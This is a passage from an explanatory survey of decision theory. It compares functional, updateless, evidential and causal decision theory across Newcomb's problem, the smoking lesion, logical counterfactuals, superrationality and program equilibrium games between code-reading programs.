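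In another proposal, the agent keeps its computing power but stops reasoning as soon as it finds a short proof that the predictor's guess will match its choice. The predictor can then follow the agent's reasoning up to that point. This works only if a short proof exists and the agent finds it before learning what is in the box. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong discussion, also mentions Dai's UDT2. Dai thought UDT2 did better than UDT1.1 on Drescher's problem but was less elegant than hoped.

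A contributor to the same discussion imagines a long series of these problems, in which the agent and the predictor both know how all the earlier ones turned out. A predictor that learns from this record will eventually predict whatever policy the agent follows, regardless of the agent's source code. The problem then becomes fair, but only in the long run. An agent facing its last predictor gains no later reward by giving up $1,000.

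One could also accept that Drescher's problem is unfair. Another contributor had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT, one of which consists of programs that can consult an oracle for the halting problem, and found that Drescher's problem belonged to none of them. Excluding it makes UDT easier to defend, but an agent that meets such a predictor still gets only $1,000. Dai saw no reason to excuse a theory from a problem that seemed solvable without doing worse on others, and preferred to look for the best trade-offs across the problems that agents will actually face.

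### Opponents that compare code and opponents that test conduct

When two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code, each is in the position of the predictor. An opponent that compares source text reacts to the other program's procedure. For example, CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would defect against a program that made all the same moves but had one extra blank line in its code.

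In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Daniel Filan recalls a milder version from a tournament. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated if the opponent's text contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you", and defected otherwise. Filan doubted that this made sense, but thought it could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computing. With the payoffs used earlier, a program that always defects would get 1 against such an opponent. If its author pasted in the string as a comment, it would get 5 while still always defecting.

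An opponent that tests what an agent does responds to the agent's input-output mapping. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, however that program is written. But a version of FairBot that can search only short proofs will defect against a cooperative program that is too complicated for it to analyse. It can therefore treat two programs differently even if they have the same mapping, like the quick and slow one-boxers. A programmer who wants other programs to cooperate has a reason to write code whose behaviour they can work out quickly.

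## What would follow if a fixed function gave a different output?

FDT ranks an agent's options by what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. Nobody has a settled method for working this out.

### The rule and its graph

FDT uses the graphs that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. Each node is a variable, and an arrow means that one variable influences another. Pearl's operation do(X = x) sets X to the value x, removes the arrows that point to X, and recalculates the probabilities of the variables that X influences, directly or indirectly. All other variables keep their probabilities.

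Let P be the agent's probabilities, G its graph, x its observations and V the value of the outcome. Using E for expected value, Yudkowsky and Soares have each theory choose the act a that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

- EDT: E[V given Act = a, Obs = x]
- CDT: E[V given do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- FDT: E[V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

In the last line, FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the agent's own graph. It represents the output of the FDT calculation for those inputs, so the graph includes the result of a calculation that uses the graph. This circularity is harmless because the agent doesn't need to know the node's value in advance, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

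In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant, so x drops out and the graph is:

```
              +--> Act --------------------+
FDT(P, G) ----|                            |--> Payoff
              +--> Prediction --> Box B ---+
```

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the FDT node to "one-box". This changes both the act and the prediction, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Setting the node to "two-box" lowers that probability to 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as for EDT, so FDT one-boxes. A CDT agent sets the Act node instead. No arrow leads from that node to the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.

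An agent that knows it follows FDT will be almost sure that it will one-box and that the box is full. It still one-boxes because it evaluates two-boxing by changing the FDT node, and in that hypothetical case the box is probably empty. The agent doesn't need to believe that its choice sends a signal back in time.

The graph for the copy Prisoner's Dilemma has the copy's move in place of the prediction. With the payoffs used earlier, setting the node to "cooperate" yields 3 and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so FDT cooperates. The dominance argument for defecting keeps the copy's move fixed while the agent's move changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If the link between the two moves stays fixed instead, cooperating is the dominant choice. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance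 can't settle which theory is right.

A correlation alone doesn't justify an arrow from the FDT node. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) describes a case in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The output of the agent's function doesn't affect the agent's eye colour, so a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes.

### The smoking lesion

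The smoking lesion problem has the same structure as the chewing-gum example. A lesion makes people like smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time, while people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, an EDT agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so it refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

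An FDT agent also smokes, but its graph is more complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares include two function nodes, one for an agent that likes smoking and one for an agent that doesn't. The first node determines the act if the lesion is present, and the second does if it is absent. The agent can't tell which kind it is, and neither node has an arrow to the lesion or the cancer.

Let p be the probability of the lesion, and q the probability that FDT would output "smoke" for an agent that doesn't like smoking. For an agent that does like it, the values are:

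- smoke: 11,000p + (1 − p)(990,000 + 1,000q)
- refrain: 10,000p + (1 − p)(990,000 + 1,000q)

The choice makes a difference only if the agent has the lesion, and smoking is better by 1,000p.

The smoking lesion problem requires an agent not to know whether it likes smoking, which is strange. Also, if everyone followed evidential decision theory (EDT), nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", advise philosophers to abandon it, and use a blackmail case to show where EDT goes wrong.

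In that case, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these holds:

- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and the homeowner will not pay

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. Knowing its own urges might help it in the chewing gum problem, but doesn't here. On FDT's graph, the agent's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. If t is the probability of termites, an agent that would pay loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, while one that would refuse loses 1,000,000t, so FDT refuses.

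### Six theories on two axes

FDT differs from CDT in how it links functions to each other and in how it treats observations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these differences. It gives each variable a second node for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism behind an agent's act is its decision rule, which maps observations to acts.

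The taxonomy classifies decision theories by how they calculate expected utility and how they treat observations. To calculate expected utility, evidential theories condition on the choice, causal theories intervene in a graph of physical causes, and functional theories intervene in a graph that includes logical links. Under an updateful theory, the agent conditions on its observations and selects an act. Under an updateless theory, it selects a rule without conditioning on its observations.

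| | Evidential | Causal (physical graph) | Functional (logical graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** | E[V given act, Obs] | E[V given do(act), Obs] | E[V given do(act), Obs] |
| **Updateless** | E[V given rule] | E[V given do(rule)] | E[V given do(rule)] |

"EDT" and "CDT" usually mean the updateful versions, while "FDT" means the updateless functional theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent using updateful CDT takes both boxes, while an agent using any of the other five theories takes one. An updateless CDT agent takes one box because changing its rule changes the prediction.

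Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box when it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. When the second box is full, agents following any of the three updateful theories take both boxes, while agents following any of the three updateless theories take only the second. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that always take both boxes average $11,000. Agents that take only the second box when it is full, and both when it is empty, average $990,010.

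In the copy Prisoner's Dilemma, both causal theories defect and the other four cooperate. Updateless CDT defects because the players' rules both come from their shared source code, and in a physical graph, changing one player's rule doesn't change the other's. So even with an exact copy, choosing a whole mapping leads to cooperation only if the theory also links the copy's rule to the agent's own.

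MacDermott and colleagues take Dai to have intended UDT as an evidential theory, but they group it with FDT because the two seem to use the same idea of dependence. They add that neither theory has a full formal definition, which makes the comparison difficult.

### Supposing the impossible

FDT's verdicts are only as good as its graph. A researcher can test a causal graph by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording what happens. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover the logical links that FDT needs. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactual reasoning existed. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by giving FDT the graph as an input, and they call finding it perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

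The programs Adder and Divider show why this question is hard to answer. On card 6, Adder sums the numbers from 1 to 6, gets 21, which is odd, and defects. Supposing that it cooperated instead doesn't determine whether 21 would be even, the numbers would add up to something else, or Adder would treat an odd total as even. If 21 were even, other arithmetic would change too, and perhaps Divider would also cooperate, but if Adder merely misjudged the total, Divider would still defect.

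Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject one way around this, which is for the agent to ask what would happen if it used a different function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change too, the agent must imagine the predictor acting as if that function gave a different output, so it still has to work out what would follow if a fixed function did so.

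Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises three problems with impossible suppositions:

- **Anything follows from them.** A mathematician who derives a contradiction from "there is a largest prime" rejects the supposition. If FDT follows the same logic, supposing that it two-boxes implies that the box is empty, that it is full and that it contains a round square.
- **They seem to break the probability axioms.** Let A be the false claim that the function outputs "two-box". Supposing A gives it probability 1. But the agent should remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that A is false, so "not A" also has probability 1. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and they add up to 2.
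- **It's unclear how far the change spreads.** If FDT gave a different output in one problem, its output in another might change too. An act could then look good because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

The second problem also threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT. The theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preference. According to Schwarz, it requires probabilities to remain coherent under a supposition.

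Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason about mathematical claims that may be impossible. Mathematicians work out what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be false. FDT also needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a given predictor would have responded to a different output. The mathematicians' example shows that useful rules of thumb exist, but a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't yet know whether it is false, whereas an FDT agent may know exactly what its function outputs.

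They also argue that CDT has a similar problem, because its counterfactuals change the agent's act but not the agent's decision function. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that when we ask what would happen if someone one-boxed, we normally imagine that the person's decision function outputs "one-box".

### Two replies from Kocurek

Kocurek favours CDT but thinks FDT can survive this objection. One reply is that most agents don't need impossible suppositions. The number of planets could have been nine, even though the number eight could not have been nine. In the same way, "the algorithm I run" could have given a different output, because I could have run a different algorithm. Schwarz similarly suggests that the agent should suppose it is the kind of agent that chooses A.

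Kocurek argues that on this reading, FDT still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem. This reading also suits most people, who don't know exactly how they make decisions. Cooperation with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to get. If the agent had run a different algorithm, a predictor who examined the agent would have noticed, but a copy in another room might still have run the old one. To cooperate, the agent must suppose that whatever changed its own algorithm also changed the copy's.

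Kocurek's other reply is for agents that do know their own code, as some artificial agents might. Such an agent may be certain that it would run the same function even if the function's output were different, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. Philosophers already have several accounts of such suppositions. Some accounts add impossible worlds and rank them by similarity to the actual one. Others put mathematical facts into causal graphs, as FDT does. Kocurek prefers to treat the agent as temporarily giving its words a different meaning.

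This also answers the worry about the probability axioms. Under the supposition, the agent might be certain of both "A" and "not A", using "not" in an altered sense. The theorist describing the agent can keep the ordinary meaning of "not", and in that language the probabilities of A and its negation still add up to 1.

The answer makes the agent's probabilities coherent but doesn't settle what they should be. Kocurek accepts that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which ones. In the card example, the agent would still need to know whether to reinterpret "even", which might affect Divider, or only the description of Adder. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which graphs or similarity rankings bring the most utility.

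### Proofs that come true when the agent acts on them

Another approach is to define logical counterfactuals through proof. Like the agent in Slepnev's version of Drescher's problem, an agent A looks for proofs of statements such as "if A takes this act, it gets this much", and takes the act with the highest proven payoff. But in formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so every such statement about an act that A doesn't take is true, whatever the payoff.

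*Embedded Agency* illustrates the trouble with a choice between $5 and $10. Let S be the statement "if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets nothing". If A acts on the first statement of this form that it proves, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof and A finds it. A takes the $5, because $5 is more than nothing.
2. A gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't take the $10.
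3. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. S is therefore provable, and A finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Both halves of S are true, yet relying on S costs the agent $5.

Searching for short proofs first doesn't solve the problem. In a complicated world, a legitimate proof that taking the $10 yields $10 may be long, while the spurious proof stays short because it mostly concerns the agent's own choice. In a remedy Casper describes, the agent defies any proof about what it will do. If it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. A proof of S then no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5, so step 1 fails. This blocks the spurious proof, but it doesn't define what would have happened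 if the agent had acted differently.

Uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example for EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100 and is almost certain to take the $1. It would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disturbed its brain, and it would then need a $1,000 hospital check. Taking the $100 therefore looks like a loss of $900, so the agent takes the $1 and its belief about itself comes true. An FDT agent avoids this because its graph has no arrow from its function's output to the cosmic ray.

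### Does FDT have any content?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that FDT almost never gives a verdict. A realistic predictor doesn't run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, so to apply FDT even to Newcomb's problem, we would need to know whether the predictor's algorithm would also have changed if the agent's had given a different output. The essay claims that no fact settles this, and that no fact even settles whether two processes run the same algorithm. It separately objects to FDT's advice in cases such as one where the agent can see a bomb in the box.

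A natural repair is to ask what the agent would expect if it learned that its algorithm outputs "one-box". The essay's objection is that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose a predictor looks only for a gene that correlates with two-boxing. An agent following the repaired theory would one-box, although its algorithm has no influence on the gene. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because the predictor could use an algorithm to check for the gene.

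MacDermott and colleagues would accept updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT. It needs no logical graph, and they think it probably differs from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If all the agents in a population followed the same theory, the correlation between gene and choice might disappear. But anyone who thinks the gene case is well defined, and that two-boxing is the right choice in it, still needs to distinguish correlation from dependence.

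Levinstein and Soares had already accepted that FDT is underspecified without a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, but they thought the right links in the graph were clear in the cases they discussed. This defence is reasonable for exact copies, where FDT's rule gives a definite answer once the graph includes the link. It is weaker for predictors that use rough approximations, since different graphs can then give different verdicts.

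A blog post written in reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), accepts that FDT is underdefined and replaces impossible suppositions with matches that an agent can check. Its version works in four steps:

1. Find the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match the agent's own decision process, once their inputs and outputs have been relabelled.
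3. For each match, find the best input-output mapping for the agent, assuming that the other process follows the same mapping if the match is real and behaves as CDT expects if it isn't.
4. Adopt the best mapping if it beats CDT's act, and otherwise follow CDT.

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns probability r to the other player's decision process matching its own, and expects the other player to defect if it doesn't match. Cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates when r is above 1/3. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if the predictor simulates it. It takes both boxes if the predictor checks a gene, because it has no evidence that its decision process matches the gene.

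Evidence for a match can come from reading code, testing the two processes on many inputs or running randomised trials of a predictor. This makes the theory usable, but two agents facing the same problem may choose differently because only one of them finds the match, and tests on some inputs can't rule out a difference on others. According to the post, the method would also fail against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option.

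## Can different algorithms cooperate without seeing each other's code?

Two players who can't inspect each other's code may still know they face the same problem. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) thought this could be enough for them to cooperate. He used the term "superrational" for players who recognise that the dilemma is the same for everyone in it, and that the other players can recognise this too.

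### The symmetry argument

Applied to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both players have the same payoffs and the same information.
2. Both reason well, and there is one right answer for anyone in their position.
3. Both will therefore make the same move, so each gets either 3 or 1.
4. Since 3 is more than 1, each should cooperate.

Fourny (2017) describes this as reasoning only on the diagonal of the payoff table. The outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium, and in this game it isn't one.

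Hofstadter also put a 20-player version to a group of colleagues. If each player made a single move that counted against all 19 others, the payoffs used here would give each player 57 if everyone cooperated and 19 if everyone defected. A lone defector would get 95. According to Fourny, the mathematics writer Martin Gardner compared the challenge to Newcomb's problem and then defected with some regret.

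A player can accept steps 1 to 3 and still defect, because those steps show only that the two moves will match, and the moves would also match if defecting were the right answer. Step 4 reaches cooperation only by treating the player's own choice as settling both moves, which CDT doesn't allow. LessWrong's article on superrationality notes that Hofstadter worked from examples and never published a full theory. From those examples, the article infers the principle that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if they also controlled the other player's policy.

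It matters whether the players share a policy or only a move. In the earlier game, the numbered copies earn money only if one says A and the other says B, so they earn nothing if they give the same answer. They succeed by sharing a mapping that gives different answers for the numbers 1 and 2.

### From copies to different programs

Hofstadter's argument starts from the players' situation, while an agent using UDT or FDT looks for a link between the players' outputs. Programs with different code can have linked outputs, just as two calculators of different designs show the same sum. One decision program might check the options in alphabetical order and another in reverse, but both will return the same option if they search for the highest expected utility and there is no tie.

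A UDT agent, S, treats the output of a logically equivalent program, S′, as a consequence of its own choice. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai also allows for programs that are related to S but not equivalent, such as an S′ that returns only the first bit of S's output. If the first bit were S's move and the second its choice of message, S's output would determine the other program's move but not its message.

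If two programs agree on only some inputs, the best mapping may cooperate on only some inputs. In the earlier game, where both players see a card numbered 1 to 8, S′ might copy S's move on seven cards and always cooperate on card 6. If S knows this, it does best to cooperate on the seven cards and defect on card 6, for an average of (7 × 3 + 5)/8 = 3.25. S′ then averages only 21/8, about 2.6. If S doesn't know which card is the exception, it averages 3 by cooperating on every card and (7 × 1 + 5)/8 = 1.5 by defecting on every card.

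*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an unnamed correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies FDT to the dilemma. Two agents who know that they both follow FDT cooperate, because each is in effect choosing for both. Game theorists usually assume that players know each other to be rational. Soares argues that this amounts to assuming that everyone knows everyone uses CDT, and that the prediction changes from defection to cooperation if everyone uses FDT instead.

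Two agents that follow the same theory can still fail to cooperate. FDT's function takes the agent's beliefs and graph as inputs, so two FDT agents with different beliefs about each other evaluate it on different inputs. If one wrongly thinks the other's move is independent of its own, it will defect.

Soares's correspondent suggests another kind of partial similarity, in which two programs choose at random but share the probabilities they use. Suppose both cooperate with probability p and make independent draws. Each expects

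3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. An agent whose choice of p settles the other program's p as well should therefore always cooperate. If p also depends on private information, each agent has to estimate what the other has seen.

### How strong must the link be?

The earlier calculation for EDT showed that, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better if the chance of a match is above 5/7. For other payoffs, the threshold is

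(T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

This assumes that a match is equally likely whichever move the agent makes. If it isn't, let a be the probability that the other player cooperates when the agent cooperates, and b the probability that the other player cooperates when the agent defects. EDT then favours cooperation when 3a is more than 4b + 1. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the agent should defect, but if a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, it should cooperate, even though the average chance of a match is 0.7 in both cases. This is because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so there is more reason to defect when the other player is likely to cooperate whatever the agent does.

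Players can also match by luck. Suppose there is a probability r that the two outputs are linked, and that without a link the other player cooperates with probability c whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then better when r is above (1 + c)/(3 + c):

| Chance that an unlinked player cooperates (c) | Link needed (r) |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1/3 |
| 1/2 | more than 3/7 |
| 1 | more than 1/2 |

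The middle row agrees with the 5/7 threshold. If r is 3/7, half of the remaining 4/7 match by chance, for a total of 5/7.

### Which matches count?

EDT and FDT differ on which matches belong in this calculation. According to the philosopher William MacAskill in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), EDT counts every correlation with the act, while FDT counts only those that would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

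Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can cooperate by leaving the payment she arranged in place, or defect by secretly replacing it with $1,000 for herself. They come from the same population, and Alice doesn't know what share of it would cooperate. If she thinks every share equally likely, cooperating raises her probability that Sue cooperates from 1/2 to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3.

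With these payoffs, Alice should cooperate under EDT. Neal calculates that this would hold until she knew as much as if she had seen about 1,000 similar people choose, half of them cooperating. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, she should defect under EDT from the start, because 2/3 is less than 5/7. Under FDT, the evidence Alice's choice gives about the population is not by itself a reason to cooperate, because a different output from her function would change Sue's choice only if Sue's choice depended on the same function.

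Neal favours CDT and thinks Alice should defect. If such people were paired at random, cooperators would end up $1,000 poorer than defectors on average. Cooperators could do better if the population contained groups with different habits and each person met someone from their own group. But Alice can't choose her group, so Neal thinks this gives her no reason to cooperate.

MacAskill makes a similar point against FDT. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only that Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box. FDT would then seem to recommend two-boxing, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people work like this, which would mean that FDT rarely recommends one-boxing, the answer that made it attractive.

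Suppose there are equal numbers of Scots and English people, that 80% of Scots and 20% of English people one-box, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and nobody else. The average payoffs are:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | $800,000 | $201,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall, but only because most of them are Scots. Within each nation, two-boxers have $1,000 more. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing here, and the table supports this. An EDT agent that knew its nationality and how the predictor worked would two-box too. But as MacAskill replies, the original case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor made its predictions. FDT's supporters now have to show that an agent would have been richer if its own function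 had returned "one-box", not just that one-boxers end up richer.

Neal considers another reading, on which FDT one-boxes even against this kind of predictor. The predictor learned from earlier participants, who also had decision functions, so the agent could suppose that their choices would have been different too. Neal finds this extravagant. The reading would also be hard to limit, since almost anyone's past choices could then count as depending on the agent's function.

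As in the argument from Cooper and colleagues, CDT can recommend one-boxing to an agent that might be the predictor's simulation. Neal concludes that FDT is unnecessary in such cases. This reasoning doesn't apply to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two different programs. Neither program is a simulation run to predict the other, and each cares only about its own payoff, so CDT still recommends defecting.

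### Does the advice jump?

MacAskill also objects that tiny physical changes could reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a lesion makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that another person looks at the lesion and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to count this person as a predictor and recommend one-boxing. There are many cases between these two, in which the person understands a little more or less of what they are doing, and the advice would have to flip somewhere among them.

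A supporter could reply that the onlooker changes nothing, because reading a lesion isn't the same as working out what the agent's function returns. But the series could continue until the onlooker simulates the agent, so the advice would still flip at some point.

Another reply is that the best choice often changes abruptly when the facts change gradually. In the table of links above, an agent that expects unlinked players to defect switches to cooperating as r passes 1/3. Both moves have the same expected value at that point, so the agent loses nothing by switching. But r measures uncertainty about whether a link exists, and in MacAskill's series the agent could know every physical detail. The reply therefore works only if dependence itself comes in degrees, which FDT has no way to measure.

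### Are two processes running the same algorithm?

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which processes share an algorithm. His example is an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that works identically, except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one. If the sign means the same abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if it marks positive numbers there, both calculators compute the same thing. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs your algorithm likewise depends on how we interpret its outputs.

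To choose a move, however, an agent needs to know which move the other program would make in response to each of the agent's possible outputs, not what the other program's symbols mean. Suppose a program called Contrary always makes the opposite move to the agent's. We could describe Contrary as running the agent's algorithm with the labels swapped, or as running a different algorithm. Either way, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it should defect.

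This answers the calculator example but not the whole objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process can run many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to translate its states into the steps of a program. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to fit the agent's algorithm under one translation. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output might then mean supposing that the economy was different too. A researcher could rule out many accidental fits by fixing the translation in advance and testing it on new inputs. Passing that test would be evidence of a link, but it wouldn't establish what the link consists of.

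### Two designers with hidden code

In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes a case that tests how far logical links extend. Omega asks two skilled people to each design an AI. The AIs first face problems such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging on their own, then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer's payoff is their own AI's total score.

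Dai thought the designers would make their AIs defect. On this view, the designers decide independently, so each gains from a defecting AI whatever the other does. But two AIs that followed timeless decision theory (TDT), and knew this about each other, would cooperate, so a designer who used TDT would have to add an exception for this one game.

Dai looked for a rule without exceptions and suggested the lookup-table procedure mentioned earlier, in which the creator's decision theory determines the entries. Dai conjectured that if the creator followed TDT, the AI would behave as TDT prescribes. If the creator followed CDT, the AI would one-box against a predictor that examined it after it was built, but defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

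Yudkowsky replied that under TDT, an agent should cooperate if doing so makes the other agent's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. This doesn't mean cooperating with every other TDT agent. He also argued that Dai was already relying on a link between the designers' choices, because predicting that skilled designers would all choose defection means guessing what their reasoning will produce and assuming that it will produce the same result in each case.

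Dai answered with the example of a designer who has a brain lesion that makes him choose defection but doesn't affect his skill. His AI would exploit everyone else's. A designer could also pretend to agree with Yudkowsky and secretly build a defector.

Suppose 60% of AIs have linked outputs, the rest always defect, and no AI can tell which kind it is facing. A linked AI averages 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 if the linked AIs cooperate and 1 if they defect, so it should cooperate. Defectors then average 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.4, but a linked AI couldn't get 3.4 by defecting, because the other linked AIs would defect too.

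The designers face a different choice. Dai pointed out that people who deliberate about which AI to build may be linked mainly to others who deliberate in the same way. Suppose 50% of AIs are linked because their designers found cooperation obvious, 40% always defect, and deliberators build the remaining 10%. If the deliberators build linked AIs, those AIs average 1.8, as before. If they build defectors, the other linked AIs still cooperate, because cooperating earns them 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and defecting would earn them 1. The deliberators' AIs then average 5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3, so even a designer who follows FDT should build a defector. If all the designers deliberated in the same way, they would be choosing between everyone getting 3 and everyone getting 1, and should build cooperators.

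A link between two programs therefore isn't enough to make their designers choose cooperation. The designers' choices also have to be linked, and strongly enough to outweigh the gain from building a defector.

Yudkowsky accepted that an agent that starts with CDT won't turn itself into a full TDT agent. If it can rewrite its code at 7 a.m., it has a reason to follow TDT towards anyone who reads the code after that, because the rewrite affects what they see. If the code stays hidden, rewriting it can't cause the other player to cooperate, so the agent keeps defecting. Dai acknowledged that the two AIs might cooperate if someone developed a way for them to prove what their source code was.

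## What changes when programs can read each other's code?

Dai's two designers had a reason to build AIs that defect, because neither AI could see the other's code. If each program can read the other's code, a designer's choice of program affects what the other program does. Designers who reason causally and care only about their own payoffs may then choose programs that cooperate.

### The program game

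A program game adds a stage to an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma: the players submit programs, and the programs' moves determine the payoffs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the two-player version with these parts:

- Σ is the set of programs a player may submit. Every program in Σ must halt and return a move when it reads any program in Σ, including itself.
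- run(A, B) is the move that program A returns when it reads B's code.
- outcome(A, B) is the pair of moves run(A, B) and run(B, A).
- U₁(A, B) and U₂(A, B) are the two players' payoffs from that outcome.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the strategies are programs. A pair of programs (A\*, B\*) is a program equilibrium if no program A in Σ gives U₁(A, B\*) > U₁(A\*, B\*) and no program B in Σ gives U₂(A\*, B) > U₂(A\*, B\*). *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definition to test language models.

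The players in this game are the people who submit the programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes it as a higher-level game between designers. The programs don't need goals or a decision theory, since they only return the moves their code specifies. A designer who follows CDT can treat the other designer's program as fixed and work out what each program they could submit would earn against it, given that the other program's move depends on the code it reads. This assumes that the code on display is the code that runs, which Dai's AIs had no way to prove.

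### Two CliqueBots in equilibrium

CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own:

```
def cliquebot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots are in equilibrium:

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
2. Suppose player 2 submits a different program, B, while player 1 keeps CliqueBot. B's text doesn't match, so CliqueBot defects.
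3. Player 2 then gets 0 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. If B cooperates with probability p, player 2 gets 1 − p on average.
4. All of these payoffs are below 3, so player 2 can't gain by switching. The same argument applies to player 1.

The proof doesn't use the temptation payoff of 5. A player can get that payoff only by defecting against an opponent who cooperates, and CliqueBot defects against every program except its own copy. Two CliqueBots would therefore still be in equilibrium however large the temptation payoff was.

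A designer can gain by submitting CliqueBot without being sure that the other designer will too. Suppose the other designer submits CliqueBot with probability q, and otherwise submits DefectBot, which always defects. Submitting DefectBot earns 1 in either case. Submitting CliqueBot earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is more than 1 whenever q is above 0. In the ordinary dilemma, CDT recommends defecting however likely the other player is to cooperate.

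Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code, because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, programs that always make those equilibrium moves are also in equilibrium.

### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to make sense of Hofstadter's symmetry argument, an earlier version of which appeared in Anatol Rapoport's work in 1966. Using an idea from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, Howard assumed that players know each other's programs instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational.

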